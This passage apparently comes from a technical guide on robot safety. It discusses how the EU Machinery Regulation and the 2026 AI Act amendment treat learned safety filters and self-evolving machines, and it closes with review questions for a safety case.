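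Several of these provisions depend on hidden state, though none sets a maximum failure rate or prescribes a test for hidden state. For instance, control systems must be designed so that no piece the machine holds can fall. Whether a gripper meets this requirement depends on the load's mass and friction, even if the robot cannot measure them. The manufacturer must also establish the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, which should state the assumed load range.

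Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data about safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year.

If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it alone. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirm that a notified body must take part. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. A learned filter that protects people could fall under this rule, while a world model that only plans the task might not.

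However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also those whose parameters changed during training and then stayed fixed. Most of the latent filters described above belong to the second group. The Commission is preparing guidance, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released only four chapters by November. The drafting group had not fully agreed on the part about AI safety functions. A manufacturer who plans to self-certify a frozen filter should therefore seek a formal opinion first.

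In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from direct application of most high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize this change on behalf of European trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the error. They fear that the new requirements will be weaker and leave a gap until 2028. EUROGIP in effect replies in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change moves the obligations without abolishing them, and that the existing safety requirements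 still apply. It adds that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

The gap exists only partly because machinery was moved out of the AI Act. The law that moved it also postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. In the forklift example, the Machinery Regulation's recording rule does not entitle an injured worker or a safety representative to see the data, because it provides the data only to show an authority that the machine complies.

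Until the new requirements have their own standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act standards to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. A quality management system can ensure that engineers keep their test records, but it does not determine how many full bottles they should test.

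### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many weak points in a safety case by asking for specific numbers and records:

1. Which physical quantities can change the outcome without changing what the robot observes, and how did the team look for them?
2. Did the labels, the calibration and the final trials all use the same definition of harm?
3. How many trials contained each hidden condition, and could the robot have recognized the condition from some accidental clue?
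4. How many different objects, sites and people did the trials include, as opposed to repeated runs?
5. Did the team test the exact software, sensors and fallback policy that it will deliver?
6. How many versions and thresholds did the team try before the one it reports?
7. What is the miss rate for the hazard that the filter detects worst?
8. Does the fallback work when the hidden quantity has its worst value and the filter intervenes late?
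9. Which forces and loads can the tester set in the simulator, and which can the tester only infer from a picture?
10. Which assumption would raise the total risk most if it were wrong by a factor of ten, and what evidence rules that out?
11. Which observation after release would show that the bound no longer holds, and who has the authority to stop the robots?
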